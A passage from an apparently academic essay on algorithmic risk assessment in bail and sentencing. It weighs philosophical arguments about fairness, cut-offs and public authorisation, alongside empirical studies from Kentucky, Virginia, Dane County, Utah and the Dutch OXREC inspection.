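Whether two cases are alike also depends on the purpose of the decision. If punishment should match blame, two burglars who did the same thing for the same reasons are alike, even if one is more likely to reoffend. If punishment should prevent crime, the difference in risk can justify different sentences. In *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, Pruss argues that risk tools commit courts to the aim of preventing crime without anyone having to defend it.

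Pruss uses the term "domain distortion" for a tool's effect on how people think about the field where they use it. The commission that drafted the American federal sentencing guidelines in the 1980s allowed criminal history to affect sentences but excluded traits with little moral significance, even if they helped to predict reoffending. COMPAS scores, by contrast, depend partly on education and family relationships. A judge who lengthens a sentence because of a COMPAS score gives weight to these facts, though they have little to do with how much the defendant is to blame.

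Pruss also connects the tools with legal formalism, the belief that the law has one correct answer that officials can work out mechanically. This charge is less convincing, because a risk tool forecasts conduct and doesn't interpret statutes. A judge who uses the forecast must still decide what the law requires. Eaglin argues more broadly in *Technologically Distorted Conceptions of Punishment* that sentencing technologies subtly change the ideas that shape punishment.

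Judges considered the risk of reoffending long before they had these tools, as Pruss concedes, so the size of the change is an empirical question. The change may be small if judges have only replaced an intuitive estimate with a numerical one. But the argument still limits what an outcome theorist can claim, because a tool's success at preventing crime can't show that preventing crime is the purpose of sentencing.

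### Chiao's three readings

Chiao doubts that the demand for individual treatment gives courts a reason to reject risk tools. He considers three things the demand might mean, one of which is that courts needn't treat like cases alike. If it means that, it is an objection to law in general, because statutes and precedents also require judges to decide on a limited set of facts.

This view may mean that no two cases are alike. Chiao replies that under bail law, courts need to decide only whether each defendant's risk is too high, and two defendants can both be over the limit without being identical. He adds that if no two cases were comparable, nobody could show that a court had treated Black defendants worse than white defendants in the same position.

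He takes more seriously the worry that tools miss relevant facts a judge would notice. But he thinks researchers have to test this for each tool and compare the tool with real judges, who often decide quickly and with little information. Some tools are crude, but that doesn't prove that all tools must be, just as a sixteen-pixel picture of the Mona Lisa doesn't prove that no digital image could capture the painting.

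Judges also generalise from past cases. A judge who worries about Owen's missed court date is relying on what earlier defendants did, without having counted them. Judges' impressions of a person can also mislead them. Pruss describes an experiment in which Spamann and Klöhn gave US federal judges fictitious cases, varying the strength of the precedents and how appealing the defendant was. The defendant's legally irrelevant personal characteristics predicted the decisions better than the precedents did, though the judges mentioned only the law in their written reasons.

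This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that judges assess people as individuals and tools assess them only as members of groups. It is weaker against Jorgensen, who objects to certain generalisations no matter who makes them. A judge who detained Owen on the grounds that young men are unreliable would violate her conditions just as the PSA does. She also objects to cash bail, which needs no forecast, because it keeps poor people in jail while richer people can pay to leave.

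A judge does have one advantage over a points table, because Owen can tell a judge why he missed court. Chiao accepts that courts should use tools in ways that let them consider such facts. Louisiana's parole law did not let officials consider the facts in Calvin Alexander's favour.

### Race and gender as inputs

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that a tool can discriminate by race even if nobody gives it information about race, because other facts can stand in for it. Even average temperature can do so, because American districts where lenders once refused loans to Black residents now have more pavement and fewer trees, which makes them hotter. They also argue that even if removing race worked, neutral treatment would preserve existing disadvantages and make them seem unreal. Their most important objection to removing race is that officials who can't see it can't tell how far injustice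 has influenced a score, and so can't judge which cases are alike.

They don't think adding race to the data is enough either. A Black woman's disadvantages aren't the average disadvantages of Black people added to those of women, and the same decision may do her more lasting damage than it does a white woman. Officials still have to think about these differences.

Accuracy is a separate reason to include such traits. In Broward County, women with high COMPAS scores were less likely to reoffend than men with high scores. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a tool that ignores gender overstates women's risk. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) describes a similar problem with the PSA's measure of violence and suggests adding race and gender where the law allows. *Designing Equitable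 Algorithms* (2023) notes that including the trait typically corrects such errors, but that the public may not accept its inclusion.

On an outcome-based account, a tool should use gender if this improves the results overall. Jorgensen's procedural account forbids it, because gender is outside people's control. But either choice is hard to reconcile with her own principle that people should not carry a burden for other people's crimes. Ignoring gender raises a woman's score partly because men with similar records reoffend more often, while including it raises men's scores because of what other men did. A court could lower women's scores and leave men's unchanged, but that would be a policy choice as well as a correction to the forecast.

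Race raises the further problem that arrest records reflect policing. *Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* compares setting different cut-offs for Black and white defendants with giving the same facts different weights. With different weights, a tool might add one point per drug conviction for a Black burglar and two for a white one, because police target Black Americans disproportionately for drug arrests. If each burglar has two drug convictions and 6 points from the rest of their file, the Black burglar scores 8 and the white burglar 10, so a cut-off of 10 classes only the white burglar as high risk.

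Hellman argues that different weights could be lawful in the United States even if different cut-offs weren't, because race would only help to interpret other evidence. The example makes this doubtful, since race alone determines which burglar is high risk. The methods still differ morally. If Black defendants have a more lenient cut-off, every white defendant would be better off under that cut-off. Different weights can make forecasts more accurate for both groups, and some white defendants would do worse under the weights for Black defendants.

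Skeem and Lowenkamp, in *Using Algorithms to Address Trade-Offs Inherent in Predicting Recidivism*, studied 67,784 Black and white people under federal supervision. They found that an algorithm with access to race could reduce the imbalance in error rates while largely keeping its predictive value. This gives an outcome theorist a reason to allow race as an input, but Jorgensen would still exclude it because nobody can change their race.

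Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach have a procedural reason to include race, since officials need to know where injustice may have affected a case. But they wouldn't let a more accurate score replace deliberation. The white burglar might have grown up poor in a heavily policed town, and a judge who relied only on the racial weights wouldn't learn that.

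## The view that a tool must be publicly authorised and open to challenge

Even when a judge considers a defendant's case carefully, other people have already decided what counts as high risk. On some procedural accounts, those people need public authority to make that decision, and defendants need a practical way to challenge its consequences.

### The value judgment in a cut-off

The right cut-off for detaining people before trial depends on how bad a needless detention is compared with a missed offence. Suppose p is the chance that a defendant will offend if released. Detention is the less costly choice when:

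p × cost of a missed offence > (1 − p) × cost of a needless detention

Solving for p gives the risk above which the court should detain:

cut-off = cost of needless detention / (cost of needless detention + cost of missed offence)

If a county detains everyone above a 20% risk, it must be treating a missed offence as four times as bad as a needless detention. Among 100 defendants who each have exactly a 20% risk, releasing everyone would lead to about 20 offences, and detaining everyone would mean about 80 needless detentions. The two policies are equally bad only if one offence is as bad as four needless detentions.

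| Detain above a risk of | One missed offence is as bad as |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 needless detentions |
| 20% | 4 needless detentions |
| 50% | 1 needless detention |
| 91% | one-tenth of a needless detention |

The last row comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. He was writing about punishment, but a court that applied his ratio to bail would need to be about 91% sure that a defendant would offend before detaining them. Fewer than 20% of defendants in the highest band of the federal pretrial tool face a new charge, so a court that detained all of them would be treating a missed offence as more than four times as bad as a needless detention.

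The formula also contains a value judgment, because it counts no harm from detaining someone who would have offended. Huq's calculation counted the harm of jail in either case. On his approach, a 20% cut-off implies that an offence is five times as bad as a detention. Both versions need a single figure for the harm of an offence, whether it is shoplifting or a killing.

Officials can set a cut-off without thinking about this ratio. COMPAS only ranks people against a comparison group, so a county that detained everyone who scored 8 to 10 would commit itself to some ratio, but it couldn't work out which one until it had measured how often local people with those scores reoffend.

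### Who should make these choices

*Constructing Recidivism Risk* (Eaglin, 2017) explains that the cut-off is only the last of several policy choices in a risk tool. Developers first choose whose records to study. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission studied people from four of the state's 67 counties. Developers also decide what counts as reoffending and over how long. The team behind Ohio's tool chose new arrests within a year, largely because waiting for later stages of the criminal process would have lengthened the study. Even cleaning the data takes judgment. If a file describes a 27-year-old who has just finished a 100-year sentence, one researcher might change the sentence to ten years, another to one year, and a third might discard the file.

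Some of these choices conflict with decisions that legislatures or courts have already made. When Eaglin was writing, Minnesota did not allow judges at sentencing to consider offences that had not led to a conviction. But agencies there used the LSI-R, which counts past arrests, to make sentencing recommendations. An arrest that the judge had to ignore could therefore still affect the sentence through the score. Eaglin contrasts this with a mandatory penalty, where anyone who reads the statute can see which fact triggers the punishment.

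She concludes that a tool can work exactly as its developers promise and still be illegitimate, because it doesn't reflect the values of the community where courts use it. Her remedies include inviting public comment during development, holding hearings and votes on which tool to adopt, and passing laws that define reoffending. She accepts that this would slow development, but doesn't think that is necessarily bad.

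Most residents could discuss how many people a county should jail needlessly to prevent one robbery, even if few could say much about how to weight a past misdemeanour. An elected body could set that number and leave statisticians to work out the cut-off. This arrangement would also suit many outcome theorists, who need someone to state how bad each kind of mistake is. They would still disagree with those who require public authorisation about what to do if the elected body chose badly.

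The computer scientist Reuben Binns explains that even a well-informed developer can't settle whether a system is reliable enough and morally acceptable to use, because reasonable people will always disagree about both. He turns to public reason, the idea that rules binding everyone need a justification that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their other beliefs. A county could defend a 20% cut-off by appealing to the safety of victims and the liberty of defendants, but not just by saying that the vendor recommended it.

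Public reason rules out some justifications for a risk cut-off, but it doesn't settle where the cut-off should be. A prosecutor who wants 10% and a defence lawyer who wants 50% can both appeal to safety and liberty. Somebody has to decide between them, and the case for an accountable body is that people who lose the argument can try to change the decision later, whereas they can't vote out a software company.

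Accountability to a whole county may not help the people whom the county scores most often. Okidegbe (2022), in *The Democratizing Potential Of Algorithms*, argues that officials often buy, build and oversee pretrial tools without input from the racially marginalised communities that the tools affect most. These communities already have little influence over bail policy, and she thinks the tools entrench their exclusion. She would shift power over the tools to these communities. A review on the legal site Jotwell describes a commission that would include community members and be designed to prevent technical experts from dominating them.

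There is a good argument for giving these residents more than an ordinary vote, because a majority could choose a low cut-off knowing that most of the needless detentions would happen in other people's neighbourhoods. Residents of heavily policed areas are more likely to have a relative in jail and often more likely to be victims of crime, so they have more at stake in both needless detentions and mistaken releases. Critics fear "penal populism", or public pressure for harsher punishment. Okidegbe's argument doesn't rule this out, since the commissioners could put more weight on crime than on detention. She also admits that her proposal may be incompatible with what reformers want from the tools, since a commission with real power could decide to have no tool at all.

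### California's vote on Senate Bill 10

California shows how hard it can be to tell what the public has authorised. In 2018 the state legislature passed Senate Bill 10, which would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment. Most people arrested for minor offences would have gone home without an assessment. Courts would have released others if they were rated low risk, but people rated high risk would have stayed in jail at least until they first appeared before a judge. The bail industry, which stood to lose its business in the state, promoted a referendum on the law. In November 2020 voters rejected the law, which appeared on the ballot as Proposition 25, by 56% to 44%.

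Suppose the law would have kept fewer people in jail with no increase in crime. Someone who thinks authorisation is necessary would have to say that California's courts still had no right to put it into effect after the vote. This conclusion is uncomfortable because the voters' mistake would have kept people in jail for lack of money. Arneson would ask whether referendums lead to better results over time than the alternatives. If they do, he could accept them and still regard this vote as an error.

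However, the vote is weak evidence of what Californians thought of risk tools. Rejecting the law meant keeping cash bail, so the ballot combined two questions. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* calls for ending secured money bail and releasing most people before trial, without risk tools. A voter who agreed could not vote for this. Someone who voted no might have liked cash bail, distrusted algorithms or thought the law gave judges too much power to detain.

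If the yes vote had won, voters would have approved the use of risk tools in general, but they would not have chosen how many needless detentions to accept. The law described high-risk people as those with a "significant" level of risk and didn't give a percentage. The no vote didn't end the use of risk tools in California either, since courts that already used them could continue. On Eaglin's view, a legitimate process would have had to deal with the design of the tools as well as whether to have them.

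Proceduralists can reasonably argue that a campaign promoted by the bail industry, which had so much to lose, doesn't amount to fair public deliberation. But they need a test of fairness that they would also apply to votes they win. Otherwise they would accept a vote's authority only when they liked the result, which is close to judging it by its outcome.

### Notice, a hearing and Glenn Rodríguez

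Public authorisation doesn't protect a defendant whose file contains a mistake. American law addresses such mistakes through due process, the constitutional requirement that the government follow fair procedures before taking away someone's liberty or property. The government must usually tell people what it intends to do and why, and give them a chance to answer.

The legal scholar Danielle Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation weakens two sets of safeguards. An agency often has to announce a general rule and take public comments on it, and it owes a person notice and a hearing when it applies a rule to them. A programmer who turns a policy into code can change the policy by accident, without public comment, and the software then applies the altered rule to thousands of people who can't see it. Programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits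 system, for example.

Citron proposes that systems keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. She also proposes that agencies test their software publicly and that hearing officers explain how far they relied on a computer's output. An audit trail would give Owen little more than the PSA report does, since the report already lets him show how many points a mistaken entry added.

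Purves and Davis use the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner, to illustrate secrecy. The parole board turned him down in 2016 despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, after COMPAS had rated him high risk. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported that he found an answer about disciplinary problems in his questionnaire that he believed was wrong. He couldn't show the board how much the answer mattered because its weight was secret. The board released him the following year.

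A right to check the inputs was therefore of limited use to him without some information about the method. Officials could have published the whole formula, or they could have changed the disputed answer, run COMPAS again and given both scores to the board. The second option would have shown whether the answer affected his score without revealing anything else about the formula.

Most defendants are in a worse position to challenge a score than Rodríguez was. He had time to study his questionnaire and a second hearing to argue about it. Owen's bond hearing might last a few minutes, and his lawyer might have dozens of other clients and no training in statistics. Eaglin points out that even if developers released all their data, it would mean nothing to most defendants or to the judges sentencing them. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wants courts to detain people only after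 a thorough hearing in which each side can contest the other's case. Such hearings would make a right to challenge more useful, but they would need far more court time and many more lawyers.

Citron partly answers the problem of cost. An expert paid to examine software for one person may find a fault that affects everyone the software has scored, so the cost should be compared with the benefit to all of them. A public defender's office could bring one well-prepared challenge on behalf of many clients. This protects the others only if officials correct the tool and review the earlier scores. If they change only one defendant's score, the next defendant has to bring a new challenge.

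### Checking a tool without publishing it

An audit doesn't depend on defendants having the time or skill to bring a challenge. It may not require disclosing the code either. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding a system to account. Readers may not be able to tell what published code will do, or whether an agency really ran it. Their alternative uses cryptography, and for a risk tool it would work roughly as follows:

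1. Before scoring anyone, the county settles on a formula and publishes a "commitment" to it. This is a string of characters that works like a sealed envelope. It doesn't reveal the formula, but the county can't substitute another one later without being caught.
2. When the county scores Owen, it produces a "zero-knowledge proof", a piece of mathematics showing that the committed formula gives this score for these facts. The proof reveals nothing else about the formula.
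3. Owen's lawyer checks the proof with a computer. If the county used a different formula, or changed the score by hand, the check fails.

This would give Owen strong evidence that the county had applied the same formula to him as to everyone else and had not altered it after seeing his file, but it would not show that the formula was accurate or fair. It also would not have helped Rodríguez much, because COMPAS might have processed the disputed answer exactly as its designers intended. Someone with the authority to open the envelope would still have to examine the formula and test its results.

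The method therefore allows oversight without giving up trade secrets, which some companies say is impossible. But it doesn't give defendants the understandable reasons that Vredenburgh thinks they are owed.

### What inspectors found in the Netherlands

In 2018, Dutch probation officers began using a tool called OXREC to help them advise courts and prosecutors. Researchers at Oxford University had developed it from the records of Swedish prisoners. It turns 13 facts about a person into a percentage risk of reoffending and a band of low, medium or high. Its formula was public, but *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the report of a 2025 investigation by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), found that the software had been wrong from the start.

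The most serious fault was that programmers had swapped the formulas for people in prison and people outside it. This made prisoners look safer than the correct formula would have, and other people look riskier. The software also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the 0.571 in the published formula for general reoffending. The probation service had also left out severe mental illness by treating everyone as if they didn't have it.

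To estimate the effect, the inspectors ran the possible combinations of answers through the calculation with and without the faults. For general reoffending, the band was wrong in about 21% of cases, too low in 14% and too high in 7%. For violent reoffending, it was wrong in about 6%. These figures come from simulations, so the share of real defendants with a wrong band could differ.

Openness was not enough to expose the faults, which went unnoticed for years. Every advisory report that used OXREC stated the percentage, and the inspectors found 97 published court rulings that mentioned the tool. In principle, a lawyer could have put a client's details into the published formula and noticed that the result didn't match. Cryptographic proofs could have exposed the faults if the service had committed to the published formula, but if it had committed to the faulty program, they would only have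 confirmed that the same program was used for everyone.

Individual challenges were also poorly suited to finding most of these errors, because two-thirds of the wrong bands for general reoffending were too low. A defendant whose band is too low has no reason to complain and may not know about the error. Any harm falls on a future victim, who has no part in the hearing. An inspectorate can look for bands that are too low as well as those that are too high.

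The inspectors found problems with the cut-offs too. On OXREC, "high" meant at least a 50% risk of general reoffending or a 30% risk of violent reoffending. On another tool that the same service used for men accused or convicted of sexual offences, "high" began at 19.6%. There may be good reasons for a lower cut-off for sexual offences, but officers who used that tool saw the band but not the percentage, so they could easily have assumed that "high" meant the same on both tools.

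Public criticism had achieved little. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OXREC's neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity. The responsible minister told parliament that the score reflected a person's social and economic position. According to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, neither the minister nor the probation service explained why the score couldn't also reflect ethnicity, and the service took no steps to measure or prevent discrimination. The minister had answered to parliament for the tool, as democratic accountability requires, but nobody had tested whether the answer was true.

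The inspectors told the service about their first findings in July 2025, and the service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn. It suspended OXREC on 12 February 2026, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament. The service planned to resume using the tool once it had made all the improvements.

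An outcome theorist can welcome all of this, since the inspection found errors that made the forecasts worse. A proceduralist would also point to the defendants who were placed in too high a risk band. The ministry says it can't establish whether the errors changed officers' advice or any sentence, because nobody can reconstruct an officer's judgment afterwards. If officers had recorded their own estimate before and after seeing OXREC's, these defendants would have had some evidence of whether the wrong score had counted against them.

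## Whether risk tools improve decisions once judges use them

An accurate tool can fail to improve bail or sentencing. The judge may ignore the score, or none of the judge's options may change what the defendant does. The outcome-based case for risk tools therefore depends on what happened in courts that adopted them.

### Kentucky after 2011

In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions and made release without money bail the default for people rated low or moderate risk. Judges could still set money bail if they gave a reason. The state used its own tool at the time and later replaced it with the PSA.

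The American Constitution Society (2018), a lawyers' organisation, estimates that the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, uses data on more than a million cases to examine what judges did. At first they set money bail less often, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and over time the judges returned to their earlier practices. Missed court dates and new arrests both increased.

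This is a poor result by an outcome theorist's standards. If judges had used the scores to release safer people in place of riskier ones, Kentucky could have released more people without more of them missing court. An outcome theorist can fairly reply that judges who mostly disregard a tool haven't tested it, but Kentucky's law lets judges disregard the tool, and most places that use risk tools at bail have similar rules. The study is also limited because it compares Kentucky before and after a statewide change. The same law reduced penalties for some drug offences, so the tool may not account for everything that changed.

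The economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override the recommended default and set money bail for a Black defendant with a moderate score than for a similar white defendant. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges treated "moderate" as low risk when the defendant was white and as a sign of higher risk when the defendant was Black. Another part of the racial gap arose because judges in counties with more white residents changed their practice more. Stevenson's study found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for regional trends. The two findings are compatible because a defendant given money bail may pay it and avoid detention. But an audit of the Kentucky tool alone would have missed the problem Albright found, because it arose after the tool had produced its score.

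### Young defendants in Virginia

Virginia introduced risk assessment at sentencing to find people convicted of drug and property offences who could safely stay out of prison. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac compared sentences and reoffending before and after the change. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, describes this as the usual approach in studies of tools in use. Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low scores, so judges were taking the scores into account. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

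One reason was age. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges often sentenced them leniently. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they think young people are less to blame. A judge who gives a 22-year-old a lenient sentence may know that the defendant is high risk. A researcher who counts that sentence as a bad forecast, when it is a judgment about blame, makes the error Ludwig and Mullainathan call omitted payoff bias.

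This makes the Virginia result hard to evaluate. The judges wasted some of the tool's information if the only aim of sentencing is to prevent crime. But if a sentence should also reflect blame, they used the tool sensibly, and its benefits were bound to be smaller than one would expect from its accuracy.

*Judging Risk* reports that Virginia's judges varied widely in how they used the tool, even though reformers had praised the state as a national model, and that a survey found the judges' attitudes quite divided. Two people with the same record and the same score could therefore get different treatment depending on the judge, an inconsistency the tool was supposed to reduce.

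### The Dane County trial

Before-and-after studies can't fully separate a tool's effect from the effects of other changes. Dane County, Wisconsin, dealt with this by running a randomised trial of the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a first hearing there, a court commissioner acting as a judge decides whether to release the defendant on a signature bond (a promise to return, with no deposit) or require cash bail. The commissioner saw the PSA report in a randomly chosen half of cases. In every case, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and defence lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job and family, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020).

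Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, reported the final results. Commissioners did move towards the tool's recommendations. The change was clear among people with a new-arrest score of 5, which is Owen's score:

| New-arrest score of 5 | Signature bond | Cash bail up to $500 | Higher cash bail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
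| Commissioner saw the PSA | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Commissioner did not see it | 58% | 19% | 23% |

Someone like Owen was more likely to have to find money for bail when the commissioner had the report. In the group with the PSA, 28% of people were arrested again, compared with 27% in the group without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Danser and colleagues also found no significant difference in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

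The paper offers two explanations, both described as best guesses. One is that the PSA didn't sort people well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. Supervision may have hidden some of the difference if people with high scores got more of it.

The other explanation is that cash bail had little effect on defendants' conduct. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not with a small cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same either way. If so, even a perfect tool could have changed the conduct of only about one defendant in 20. An outcome theorist should probably conclude that the county could demand cash bail less often at little risk, whatever tool it uses.

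The trial's design could have made the PSA's effect look smaller than it was. The same commissioners decided cases with and without the PSA, so what they learned from it in one case might have affected their decisions in later ones. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how design choices change the effect on judges' decisions that a trial measures. But this carry-over would have to be large to hide a big improvement.

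The county began printing the report for every eligible defendant in custody on 3 January 2020, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The final results came out four years later. On an outcome-based account, the county had no good grounds during those years for calling the practice legitimate.

### Judge, tool, or both

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data from the same trial, covering 1,891 first arrests, to compare three ways of deciding: the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA alone. Nobody can see how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment gets round this for the first two, as an invented example shows:

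| For every 1,000 defendants | Judge alone | Judge with the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 560 | 580 |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 190 | 180 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 240 |

Because the groups were assigned at random, about the same number of people in each would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Judges with the tool gave signature bonds to 20 more of those people, so they must have demanded cash bail needlessly from 20 fewer, although the total number of needless demands is unknown. They also gave signature bonds to 10 fewer people who went on to be arrested. In this example, the tool prevents 30 mistakes per 1,000 cases.

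In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement of either kind. Judges agreed with the PSA's recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and about 75% after seeing it, but the extra agreement didn't make their decisions more accurate.

The PSA alone is harder to assess because it never decided a case in the trial. When the tool would have set a signature bond but the judge required cash bail, the result of a signature bond could not be observed, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had. They still found that it would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judges did. The judges did better if requiring cash unnecessarily is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as failing to prevent a violent offence. The PSA alone did not clearly do better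 at any ratio they tested, from 0.01 to 100.

Differences between the algorithms may explain why this result seems to contradict the New York bail simulation, in which an algorithm did better than judges. The New York algorithm was a much more complex model, and its designers could choose how many people it jailed. In cases where judges decided alone, Dane County's version of the PSA recommended cash bail 37% of the time, while the judges required it 25% of the time. A harsher rule will usually lead to more unnecessary cash bail, however accurate its forecasts are. The result may therefore be partly due to the county's grid, which the county can change.

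Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide. Its decisions were also harsher than the judges' and less accurate overall. Far more capable models now exist, so this result is weak evidence about what a current model would do. Using one would still require evidence that its decisions are better than the judges'.

### Utah's judges were harsher than the tool

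The disagreement was in the opposite direction in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports data from a second randomised trial of the PSA, covering 9,855 cases in four counties. Utah judges make the first bail decision from a paper file, without a hearing, so nobody speaks for the defendant. The file contains the charges, a police officer's account and, in the group with the tool, the PSA report.

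The PSA recommended release without cash bail for about two-thirds of defendants. Judges who hadn't seen the report released 18% of defendants that way, and judges who had seen it released 24%. Among the people the tool recommended releasing without cash bail, judges without the report still required cash from 80%, and judges with it required cash from 72%. The tool made these judges more lenient, while in Dane County it made commissioners harsher towards people with Owen's new-arrest score. Both places used the same nine facts and scores, but their local grids and judges' habits differed.

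Whether the Utah judges made better decisions with the PSA depends on how harmful cash bail itself is. Imai and colleagues calculated results for many assumed levels of that harm and found that the case for giving judges the PSA generally got stronger as the level rose. At some levels, the data couldn't settle the question. Someone therefore has to decide how harmful cash bail is before a county can use the trial to judge whether the PSA is worth having.

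Imai and colleagues also criticise what risk tools forecast. A tool estimates what a defendant will do if released, but a judge also needs to know whether bail would change it. They divide defendants into four types:

| Type | If released without cash bail | If given cash bail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
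| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

A risk score can't distinguish people whose offences bail would prevent from people who would offend regardless. Suppose two groups of 100 defendants each have a 30% risk of a new arrest if released without bail. Cash bail would prevent 25 of the 30 expected arrests in the first group but only two in the second. A perfectly accurate risk tool would give both groups the same score, even though requiring cash bail from the second group would prevent few arrests.

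Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that would take both columns into account. They haven't built such scores for any court, and doing so would be hard because no one can observe the same person both with and without bail. The estimates depend on researchers having seen everything that influenced the judge. That is plausible in Utah, where the judge had only a file, but much less so in a courtroom where the judge could watch the defendant and listen to two lawyers.

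### When judges override a score

If Owen missed court because he was in hospital, his judge has a good reason to depart from the score. To find out whether judges usually have reasons that good, the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. As *Man and machine* explains, they relied on the random assignment of cases to judges and trained software to predict the judges' own decisions. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

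The successful judges seem to have made more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, while the others reacted more to dramatic events. According to a summary in Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), judges became more likely to override the algorithm with harsher decisions in unrelated cases after someone released by a local court was arrested for a violent crime. Owen might then be treated more harshly just because his hearing came a week after a crime he had nothing to do with.

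These findings are the best evidence for making judges follow a tool more closely. However, they measure overrides by what the defendants later did, so a judge with other aims may look like a bad forecaster, as in Virginia. Other aims probably can't explain overrides that are no better than random, since a judge with a consistent aim would usually leave a pattern. Still, because judges may have other aims, the 90% figure doesn't measure how many of them reason badly.

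The sociologist Esthappan studied overrides by interviewing 27 judges in four large American courts between July 2022 and July 2023 and watching hearings in one of them. Many judges doubted the scores but used them anyway when they were short of time. One, whom he calls Judge Brown, said a score was most useful when he had just run into court and hadn't read the file. He relied on the score most when he was least able to check it, which is roughly the opposite of what advocates of human review intend.

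Judges also chose which scores to follow. Judge Garcia dismissed the high score of a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because it came from a long and mostly old record. In another case, she interrupted a defence lawyer who was citing a client's low score and ordered the man detained because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine. Both decisions are understandable, since the tools left out the weapon and old convictions may be weak evidence of what a man in his sixties will do. But if a judge may discard any score that conflicts with her view of the charge, she is still relying mainly on that view.

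Esthappan concludes that judges faced no political consequences for being harsher than the tool recommended, but did if they were more lenient and the defendant was rearrested. They feared seeing in the news that someone they had released had hurt somebody, while the news doesn't cover people who were jailed but would have caused no trouble if released. Judge Hall admitted to citing the score to justify release when a victim wanted the defendant locked up. When a score was inconvenient, judges would say "despite" it and give their own assessment of the case.

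Twenty-seven volunteers in four cities can't establish how common any of this is. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often decided in line with the tool's recommendations. The judges in the Utah trial didn't, but they are different judges, so the survey and the trial don't strictly conflict. Still, judges' own accounts of how they use a tool are a poor substitute for records of their decisions.

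Selective use is a serious problem for a procedural account. Tasioulas requires the stated reason to be the one that produced the decision. Suppose a judge detains Owen because of the charge, then mentions his new-arrest score because it also supports detention. Owen's lawyer may spend the hearing attacking the score, but winning that argument would not change the decision, even if the points table is public.

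### Relying on a human in charge

Officials often defend risk tools by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require human oversight and argues that people mostly can't provide it. They struggle to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and their corrections often make things worse. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty tool look safe and shifting the blame for its mistakes from the agency that bought it to the official who was supposed to catch them.

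Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen had earlier tested this with volunteers, who predicted how defendants would behave. Seeing a tool's forecast improved their predictions, but they still did worse than the tool alone, and they couldn't judge well how accurate either they or the tool had been. They also responded to the forecast differently depending on the defendant's race, in ways that raised their risk estimates for Black defendants. The volunteers weren't judges and nobody's liberty was at stake, so the experiment alone would prove little, but Albright's findings from Kentucky are a reason to take it seriously.

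Judges in Dane County set needless bail less often than they would have by following the PSA, which is some evidence that human review can protect defendants from an overly harsh rule. In Utah, by contrast, giving judges the last word meant that most people who would have been released under the tool's recommendations had to post cash bail. A judge's power to depart from a score can therefore protect defendants or harm them, and a statute that only preserves this power doesn't determine which.

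Before an agency could adopt a tool, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to present evidence that its officials can oversee the tool as proposed. The public would then review both. An outcome theorist could accept the demand for evidence, but the demand for public review is closer to Eaglin's view that a tool needs the community's authorisation.

### Binding the judge or changing the tool

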